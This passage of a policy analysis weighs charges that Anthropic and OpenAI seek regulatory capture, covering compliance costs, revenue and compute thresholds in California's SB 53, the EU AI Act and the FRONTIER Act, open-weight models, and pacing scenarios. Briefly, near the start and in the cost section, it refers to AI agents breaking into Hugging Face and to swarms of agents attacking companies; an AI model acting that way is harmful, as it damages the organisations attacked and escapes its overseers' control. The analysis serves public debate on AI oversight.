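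Product liability, his preferred discipline, is a kind of penalty. It applies to every company that sells in the country, and none has to wait for approval. Constantin notes that the European Union has chosen a similar course by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, so a lawsuit over it would probably have cost OpenAI little. In his September essay, Amodei fears a later incident in which a swarm of agents does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

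The companies have since moved some way towards the voluntary agreement that Sacks told them to make. OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 September. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, wrote in October that the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that at the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Such talks do not show that the companies can manage without government, because companies that were going to fail without it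 would hold them too. An agreement that held while one member had a clear chance to pull ahead would be much better evidence for Sacks's view.

The dilemma gives a sincere company a reason to want enforceable limits on any developer able to take the lead, but no reason to burden developers who are far behind. A rule that reached those developers would fit Sacks's accusation better.

### Critics who want regulation

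Other American critics shared Sacks's suspicion but rejected his conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (New Republic, 16 September), Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, developed that position the next day. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes and agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objects that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any that hinders it. He cites the share listing as evidence of the company's priorities, writing of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

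Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn similar sums from the company's own funders, they are not independent, and if they earn a fifth as much for the same work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

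Sacks and Karpf both doubted METR's independence, but Sacks took this as a reason to drop the scheme and Karpf as a reason to give it legal force. A legal mandate would give inspectors the power to stay in the building and impose penalties, but it would solve only part of the problem Karpf describes. Government inspectors also earn much less than the people they inspect and can leave to join them.

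Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and the November essay went much further. By December Douglas was attacking Amodei for wanting to give the government too much power over AI companies. Karpf is still right that Amodei asks the government to make everyone follow practices that Anthropic has already adopted, and that the rules would therefore require the least change from Anthropic.

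In a 27 September report that Yoo relayed to Korean readers, the Associated Press put the question of motive to the companies. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's testimony on the subject to a Senate committee in July 2023 supports this. That answers the suspicion that Anthropic took up safety only as its listing approached, but not Sacks's older complaint about start-ups. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

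Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, gives the report's most specific account of a benefit. In the version carried by Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), he argues that the companies can hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet. Investors would then prefer them, as would suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google. Rolfes calls the result a "wall or a moat". Unlike the benefit alleged in the regulatory version of the charge, this one needs no new law, so the White House's refusal to regulate would not prevent it. But Rolfes names no investor or supplier who turned a smaller company away over safety, and the companies' size alone would attract much of the same money.

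Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made the complaint about present harms in the same report. Her plainest example was military: "these systems are already used to kill people". Her argument depends on the assumption that attention to future catastrophe reduces attention to current damage. Events in Congress that month do not fit that assumption well. Saunders reports that House leaders scheduled a vote on a bill about who pays when data centres need new power infrastructure. The vote was set for the week after Amodei's essay, and the bill had passed its committee by 52 votes to none. Meanwhile, the Speaker was telling the companies to handle frontier safety themselves. But electricity costs are only one present harm, and an easy one for politicians to oppose. The bill does nothing about surveillance or weapons, where Shoker's worry may be better founded.

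### A Chinese reading of the June proposal

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the charge about share listings three months before the September call. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, dated 17 June 2026, begins with a timeline of Anthropic's actions. The company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May and filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June. On 4 June it published its report on recursive self-improvement, which proposed a coordinated pause, and on 9 June it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

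The researchers argue that stressing safety just before a listing makes commercial sense, because a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its rivals and raises its valuation. They add that the evidence of AI's danger was also evidence of the company's skill. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May, up from single digits before early 2025. That figure would alarm a reader worried about self-improving AI but might attract a prospective shareholder.

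The observation is shrewd, but it would apply to any honest report of a dangerous capability. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers themselves say that Anthropic had set up the institute behind the report in March and that Clark was already warning about self-improvement in early May. They treat these steps as groundwork for a campaign, but a company that was simply worried would have taken them too. They even interpret Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use as part of its brand, although the company said the refusal would cost it billions in revenue. If both losing money and making money count as marketing, nothing the company does could be evidence against the charge.

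Much of the commentary's case comes from Americans. It repeats Sacks's view that Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper open-source models, and quotes the industry analyst Holger Mueller, who wondered whether the aim was to freeze the competitive landscape. It also recalls that Altman once described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". By September he had endorsed Amodei's call, and he is now one of the four executives facing a charge he had earlier made in a different form.

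The researchers differ from Sacks on what would work. They report Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, and they doubt that a wider pause is feasible either, because outsiders cannot easily see training inside a private data centre and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement. They conclude that without enforcement by states, a corporate initiative is unlikely to solve the problem and may become a tool of geopolitical rivalry. Chinese labs are among the latecomers that a pause might restrain, so a Chinese university has some reason to be suspicious, but that does not weaken the point about enforcement.

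### Three remedies

The critics' remedies depend more on whether they believe the danger needs a public response than on what they think of Amodei. Sacks does not believe it does, so he would add no new rules and rely on liability and the market. The companies would then have no new regulator to shape. But the race would also continue unchanged unless the companies could restrain themselves, which is a problem if the danger is real.

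Karpf and Noah want rules that the companies do not write. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be much more aggressive in enforcing the law and holding AI companies liable for harm. That enforcement would not have to wait for a bill that Anthropic had helped to design. It might not protect latecomers, because even an impartial rule can favour incumbents. Officials writing such a rule would also face Douglas's question about how they know what is safe, and the companies hold much of the knowledge they need.

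Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a more radical proposal before the September call, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies began with a public mission and were then captured by market incentives. In their view, if investors decide that the companies cannot make a lasting profit, the government should take them over, run their research like the national laboratories, and run their computing as a regulated utility, like water or electricity. They cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents.

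Public ownership would remove the shareholders whose interests all these critics suspect. But the proposal depends on a market failure that has not happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Public ownership would also give the state control of frontier AI, which Sacks already considers too powerful to centralise. A government that owned two laboratories would still have to compete with Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, so it would have the same reason as any company not to slow down alone.

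## Whether safety rules raise the cost of catching up

Sacks and the Korean entrepreneur Jeong Woo-ju agree on one part of the charge, that strict safety standards would burden latecomers more than the companies asking for them. The reasoning begins with fixed costs, which a company pays however little it sells. Checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes similar specialists about the same number of weeks whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million. A large company spreads that expense over more revenue, while a small one has to charge more or earn less. This discourages people from founding or funding competitors, so some never start, and the incumbents keep customers they might have lost.

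A rule that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, and exempting small companies can give them a reason not to grow. Suppose the rule costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. If legislators exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller company pays nothing until it reaches that threshold, when it owes the full $20 million, or 4% of its revenue. If it keeps ten cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it needs another $200 million in sales to earn that back, so its owners are no better off at $700 million than just below $500 million.

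### Capture and raising rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The usual view had been that governments regulate to protect the public. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Each company in a small industry has a lot to gain from such favours, while the cost to any one voter is too small to be worth fighting, so the industry usually offers politicians more to grant them than the public offers to block them.

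One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with the railways mainly over short distances, and states where rail journeys were short tended to set stricter limits. The stated purpose of a weight limit is to protect roads, and it may well do that. Stigler looked at where the limits were strict and who gained from them. He also accepted that governments sometimes impose rules that an industry does not want.

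The theory best fits a united industry, but the AI industry was divided. Anthropic supported California's transparency law in 2025, while technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of it, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes a narrower strategy, in which a company gains by raising its competitors' costs. A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors must lose money first and hope to recover it later. Raising competitors' costs works sooner, because those competitors charge more or produce less straight away, even if they stay in business. The strategy can be profitable even when it raises the leader's own costs, as long as the price the leader can charge rises by more than its average cost. In the example above, if weaker competition let the $50 billion company charge 0.1%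 more without losing customers, it would gain $50 million a year and pay $20 million.

That gain depends on the rival having held prices down. A company with $200 million in sales does little to hold down prices in a market where several much larger ones compete. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a different kind of rival because it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. A frontier company hoping to profit from its rivals' costs would gain more from a rule that hampered cheap open-weight models than from one that added to start-ups' paperwork.

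### What Amodei asked for, and who would pay

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in the November essay. Two would limit speed, and the other three cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. Amodei now wants companies to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that this is because thieves can take a model, and it can misbehave, even if the company never releases it. Developers would also disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. The assessment requirement would probably cover more models than a rule about products, since companies train some models they never sell.

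Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test and audit for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or stop a training run inside the company. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Parekh thinks this power, combined with Amodei's proposals on pacing, comes close to requiring a licence to train.

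The power to block a model's release is a bigger threat to a newcomer than the price of a test. A leading company that has to hold back a new model still earns money from its older ones, but a newcomer whose first model fails the test may have nothing to sell, and its investors could lose all their money. Even a delay would hurt, because a company spending $1 billion a year spends about $83 million a month, though its staff would presumably do useful work while they waited. The usual estimates of compliance costs leave out both risks.

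The third principle would require September's embedded evaluators by law. Ten evaluators, each paid the $400,000 that Karpf cited for junior Anthropic staff, would cost $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and less than 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

Anthropic's June proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would publish a safety framework, report on their risks every six months, and hire at least one independent evaluator.

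The framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. It also suggests making evaluators wait before taking jobs in the industry, and randomly assigning the best-rated evaluators to high-stakes cases. These ideas answer part of Karpf's objection about independence, and Anthropic published them three months before Karpf made it.

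Whether a common fund favours incumbents depends on how it collects its money. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission to oversee frontier companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If eight companies split $40 million equally, each would pay $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay the same percentage.

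A shortage of evaluators could also favour the leaders, who already work with the few that exist. According to the State Assembly analysis, an audit requirement in an earlier version of California's 2025 law would not have begun until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would require an evaluator within six months of a law passing.

Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an approval process that would shield them from product liability. Under Anthropic's June framework, however, a company that complied would get no immunity and no legal presumption in its favour. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's later wording: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.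 That exposes Anthropic to more regulation, but each extra set of state rules adds a fixed cost that a company with a large legal department can bear more easily. The duplication has been limited so far. New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

### Where the thresholds lie

California's SB 53 places heavier duties on frontier developers with high revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even one with little revenue must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous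 calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. According to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, the law provides for enforcement only against these large developers.

The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore required little new work from the leaders, while a company newly crossing the threshold would have to write its first framework, though it could borrow from the leaders' public ones.

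The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold carries "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and has to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up valued in the tens of billions with no sales has the same basic obligations as Google. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter.

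European fines can also take a larger share of a smaller company's turnover, because the maximum for most breaches of the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to 7.5% of it, while a company with €50 billion could be fined no more than 3%.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Obernolte drafted in July, would place more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer would pay a registration fee and the cost of a yearly outside audit. A "very large" one would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months. The table lists the bill's size tests beside those in the other rules.

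| Rule | Computing power used in training | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10²⁵ operations | Any |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
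| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

Anthropic's framework is stricter than the two American texts in several ways. It covers models trained with a tenth of the computing power, and it applies all its duties at one threshold. The FRONTIER Act reserves the most expensive duty for companies about the size of the present leaders. It would also let the government raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which gives newcomers some protection against later expansion of the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes a basic audit for all frontier AI and a deeper one for the most advanced developers. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid suspicion, it could have proposed graduated duties like these. Anthropic's single threshold is still high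 enough to exclude nearly every company that calls itself an AI start-up.

SB 53's revenue threshold protects some Korean developers less than their AI revenue suggests, because it counts the total revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including companies under common control. A small AI laboratory inside a Korean industrial group could pass $500 million because of the group's sales of televisions or telephone contracts. The law would still apply only if the laboratory trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's revenue test counts only income from AI, so such a laboratory would be less likely to meet it.

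### What compliance costs

In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft of the European law then under negotiation. It is one of the few estimates that compare developers of different sizes. The Future Society first estimated the investment a model requires in chips, other hardware, energy and a year's staff, then added the cost of extra internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. For the internal tests alone, it assumed five additional full-time staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries.

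A model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed about €61 million in investment, and compliance added some €824,000, or 1.34%. At 10²⁶ operations, the investment was about €2 billion and compliance cost €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The larger developer spent 33 times as much on its model but less than twice as much on compliance, so the smaller one's burden was about 19 times as heavy relative to investment. This supports the critics' claim that compliance weighs more on smaller developers, but the burden was small even for them.

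The estimate probably understates the cost of compliance, though. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a red team (staff who attack the company's own model to find its faults) and counted only the additional work. A newcomer may have to build that team from nothing. The figures also leave out delays, blocked releases and the security needed to keep out foreign intelligence services, which may be the most expensive part of a serious safety programme. The estimate also dates from 2023, when nobody had to test for swarms of agents breaking into other companies.

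American figures are rougher. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed for the largest models and computing clusters. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations thought this far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even the higher figure is only 0.4% of revenue for a company with $200 million in revenue, but the rule required companies only to report, not to pass a test.

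Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated that compliance would take between 280 and 1,140 hours in the first year. This is weak evidence because the answers weren't based on any company's records. Rinehart has better grounds for distrusting official estimates, since federal auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

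Opponents of regulation often quote larger percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The gap between 17% and 0.07% comes mostly from the size of the project. A €400,000 bill is 20% of the cost of a product built for €2 million, but 0.02% of the cost of a model built for €2 billion. The large percentages apply to ordinary software companies, such as one selling a program that sorts job applications, and have little bearing on Anthropic's possible competitors.

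### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a technology rule with large fixed costs. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, lasted.

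The GDPR also reduced the entry of new apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

These results make the critics' fear plausible, but they apply poorly to the AI proposals. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a free app. The American texts are all much narrower. The study of websites is more useful here, because small suppliers lost business partly through their customers' choices. A website owner worried about liability could keep Google and drop a lesser-known company without checking whether either obeyed the law. Buyers of AI might do the same after a safety law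 passed, in which case exempting small developers would not help them. It might even hurt them if customers took the lack of an audit as a bad sign.

### Crossing the threshold

In August, Amodei defended Anthropic by pointing to exemptions for small companies. This was accurate but did not answer the strongest version of the complaint. A latecomer that intends to catch up expects to become large, so it has to plan for the cost of the rules even while it is exempt.

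The expectation of having to pay later matters less than it might seem. A founder might expect the company to reach the threshold in five years and pay $20 million a year from then on. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would treat those payments as a cost of about $66 million today, half the $133 million they would come to with no exemption. If only one such company in five reaches the threshold, the expected cost is about $13 million.

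Computing costs far more than compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the training programme for a single frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, with projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that because frontier training is so expensive, an organisation able to afford it can also afford the scrutiny. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the opposing belief that compliance is fatal to start-ups that depend on venture capital. Many start-ups could not survive a $20 million bill, but hardly any of them are training models with 10²⁶ operations.

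Rising training costs weaken the revenue exemption. If one model costs $1 billion in 2027, a well-funded challenger that trains a model every year will exceed the spending threshold Anthropic proposed before it earns any revenue. The rules would then cost it $20 million, or 2% of what it was already spending, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

Latecomers that can catch up cheaply have the most to lose from safety rules that add to their costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth of that in two years, well below California's threshold and just above the EU's. A company two years behind the leaders could therefore avoid the Californian law.

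An efficient newcomer would lose that advantage if legislators based the rules on what models can do. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a bill from Senator Warner that defines frontier models by their capability, though it would require only access for government testers, not approval. Anthropic suggests in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense later. With a capability threshold, the newcomer would face the full requirements as soon as it caught up, with perhaps a hundredth of the leaders' revenue to pay for them.

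The safety argument for that change is hard to dismiss. A model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company trained it cheaply. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need further legislation. The exemptions are a defence against the charge of capture only while dangerous models remain expensive to train. Public funding for testing small developers' models would protect both competition and safety, and would be compatible with the framework's suggestion of government funding for evaluators.

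The current proposals would probably add a few per cent to the cost of catching up with the leading AI companies, giving incumbents a small advantage. This estimate excludes the effect of the power to block a model.

### Open-weight developers

For a company that publishes its models, the main difficulty is any duty to monitor or withdraw a model after release. It cannot fulfil such a duty, even with more money or as it grows.

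California's current law, SB 53, avoids the problem because it requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", so publishing the weights breaks no security rule. ZwillGen (2025) notes that the law also left out two requirements of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024: yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The shutdown requirement had alarmed open-weight developers, even after legislators limited it to copies under the developer's own control. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further than SB 53. It lists releasing weights as an example of a change to a model that can require a new risk assessment and report, but it does not forbid the release.

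Amodei's proposals would be harder to meet. His June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft and proposes that the government block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. Anthropic's framework similarly allows an agency, in extreme cases, to require limits on the use of models already released. Closed developers can obey such an order within hours, but open-weight developers cannot, because other people already hold copies of their models.

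The framework also measures risk in a way that could favour hosted models over published ones. An agency could act when a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters that catch dangerous requests, and those count in its favour. Users of a published model can delete the filters. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get opposite results, although models of equivalent capability are also supposed to be held to the same standards under the framework. A careful regulator would probably be stricter still before an open release, because it could not correct a mistake afterwards.

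This treatment follows from a real difference in risk, and someone with no shares in Anthropic could defend it. Openness also has benefits to weigh against that risk. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* mentions that open weights can help cyber defenders and prevent a few companies from monopolising AI. Open developers would also save money on security, because they have less reason to guard a model's weights against theft once they have released them.

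But this is also where a safety rule could do most for the leaders' profits. Many latecomers adapt a published model because they cannot afford to train their own. SB 53 does not cover most of them, since only someone who has used, or intends to use, the full amount of computing power counts as a frontier developer. If the strongest developers stopped publishing, these companies would have to pay a closed developer for access or use an older model. Salop and Scheffman had this kind of effect in mind when they wrote about making a rival's supplies more expensive. It could matter much more to a Korean start-up than the price of an audit, which the start-up will never have to undergo.

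Newspim reporter Lee Hong-gyu asked whether the real purpose of the September call was to squeeze open models. The suspicion fits Anthropic better than the other companies. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter supporting open-weight AI, and Axios lists OpenAI and Google among the companies that signed. That month Amodei called for mandatory testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese developers build open-weight models, but he did not support banning the models outright. An American testing law would in any case be hard to enforce against a Chinese lab that published its weights from servers at home. It could most easily stop American developers, such as Meta and Nvidia, from publishing, along with any others that do enough business in the United States to fear a fine.

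## Whether slowing down together keeps the leaders ahead

Lee Yun-gu of Newsway suspected that slowing down together would make it easier for the leading companies to keep their technical lead. That depends on which companies have to slow down.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch found that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. Suppose a follower is improving at the same rate but is 7 points, or six months, behind the leaders. A slowdown then halves the pace of some or all developers to 7 points a year. The table shows the position a year later, where the follower's delay is the time since the leaders had the same score.

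| Who slows down | Gap after a year | Follower's delay after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 points | 6 months |
| Leaders only | None | None |
| Everyone | 7 points | 12 months |
| Followers only | 14 points | 12 months |

If only the leaders slow down, they gain 7 points while the follower gains 14, which erases their 7-point lead within a year. If everyone slows down, the gap stays at 7 points, but each point takes twice as long to gain, so the leaders' six-month lead becomes twelve months. If the slowdown applies only to followers, the gap grows to 21 points after two years.

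A slowdown that binds everyone keeps the ranking fixed, but in this example the ranking would not have changed anyway. The leaders benefit by spending less to stay ahead. If a new model costs $1 billion and adds 7 points, a leader has to fund two a year to stay ahead at the old pace and only one at the new pace. The follower also saves money, which it may need more than the leader does.

### The distance to the followers

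A six-month gap is realistic. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Amodei gives a similar figure in the November essay. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and rarely more than a few months apart from one another.

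Open-weight models may be closer. In May, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the best score rises in jumps when a company releases a model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a follower with the next frontier model above it overstates the delay, while comparing it with the next one below understates it, and that an analyst can instead fit smooth lines to both sets of scores. A difference of two or three months between estimates may therefore be due more to the method than to the models.

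The gap can look much smaller when measured in test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, although American private investment in AI was 23 times as large. This is consistent with a gap of several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. The latest estimate suggests a wider gap. At the end of November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months.

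The Chinese follower and the open-weight follower are largely the same competitor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire said Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

### Followers who learn from the leaders

In practice followers copy the leaders, so their pace depends partly on the leaders' pace, which the example doesn't account for. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other labs work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, speeds this up.

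Copying can be added to the model by assuming that a follower learns more from the leaders the further ahead they are:

follower's yearly gain = own research + c × gap

Here c measures how much the follower copies. For a follower that gains 14 points a year, half from its own research and half from copying, c is 1 when the gap is 7 points. If only the leaders slow to 7 points a year, the follower starts to catch up, but it has less to copy as the gap narrows. The gap falls to about 2.6 points after one year and 0.9 after two, and the follower never overtakes the leaders.

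A follower that only copied would stay six months behind the leaders. At the slower pace, six months is 3.5 points, so even this follower would halve the gap in capability. A more independent follower, gaining 10 points from its own work and 4 from copying, would draw level after about eighteen months instead of twelve and then go ahead. Followers' reliance on copying therefore gives the leaders some protection when they slow down alone, but the leaders still lose part of their lead.

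The result changes if someone stops the copying when the leaders slow down. The follower that got half its progress from copying them now gains 7 points a year, the same as the leaders, so the gap stays at 7 points. The outcome is the same as if everyone had slowed down, even though the follower has agreed to nothing and no pacing law applies to it.

Analysts disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to copying. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation, or training on the outputs of frontier models, helps developers get a new model to start reasoning, but disputes that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing it would slow that progress greatly. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think the influence of distillation is plausibly significant. They divide Chinese capability into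 a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation). They think the present gap matters less than what it would become if the Americans slowed down. That future gap depends on the size of the homegrown part, which nobody has measured well.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By this rough calculation, if computing power were the only difference, Chinese labs would gain about 7 points a year against the Americans' 14 and fall steadily further behind. The gap has instead stayed around seven months, so something else must account for the other half of Chinese labs' progress. It could be copying or more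 efficient use of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how labs short of computing power compete through such efficiency, as DeepSeek did.

### The speed limit and the thresholds

Two of the five principles in Amodei's November essay would slow development directly. One of them, the fourth, is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei calls waiting periods "promising", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

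The fifth principle is pacing. In September Amodei suggested two methods: limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or setting capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching progress in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

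Both principles would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei intends them for Congress, the states and other countries, but an American statute would not reach a lab that trains and releases its models in China. Coverage would also depend on the word "near", which might or might not include a developer six months behind. Anthropic's own trial of the waiting period, which lasts only 14 days, covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If a law used that wording, a follower would never have to wait while catching up.

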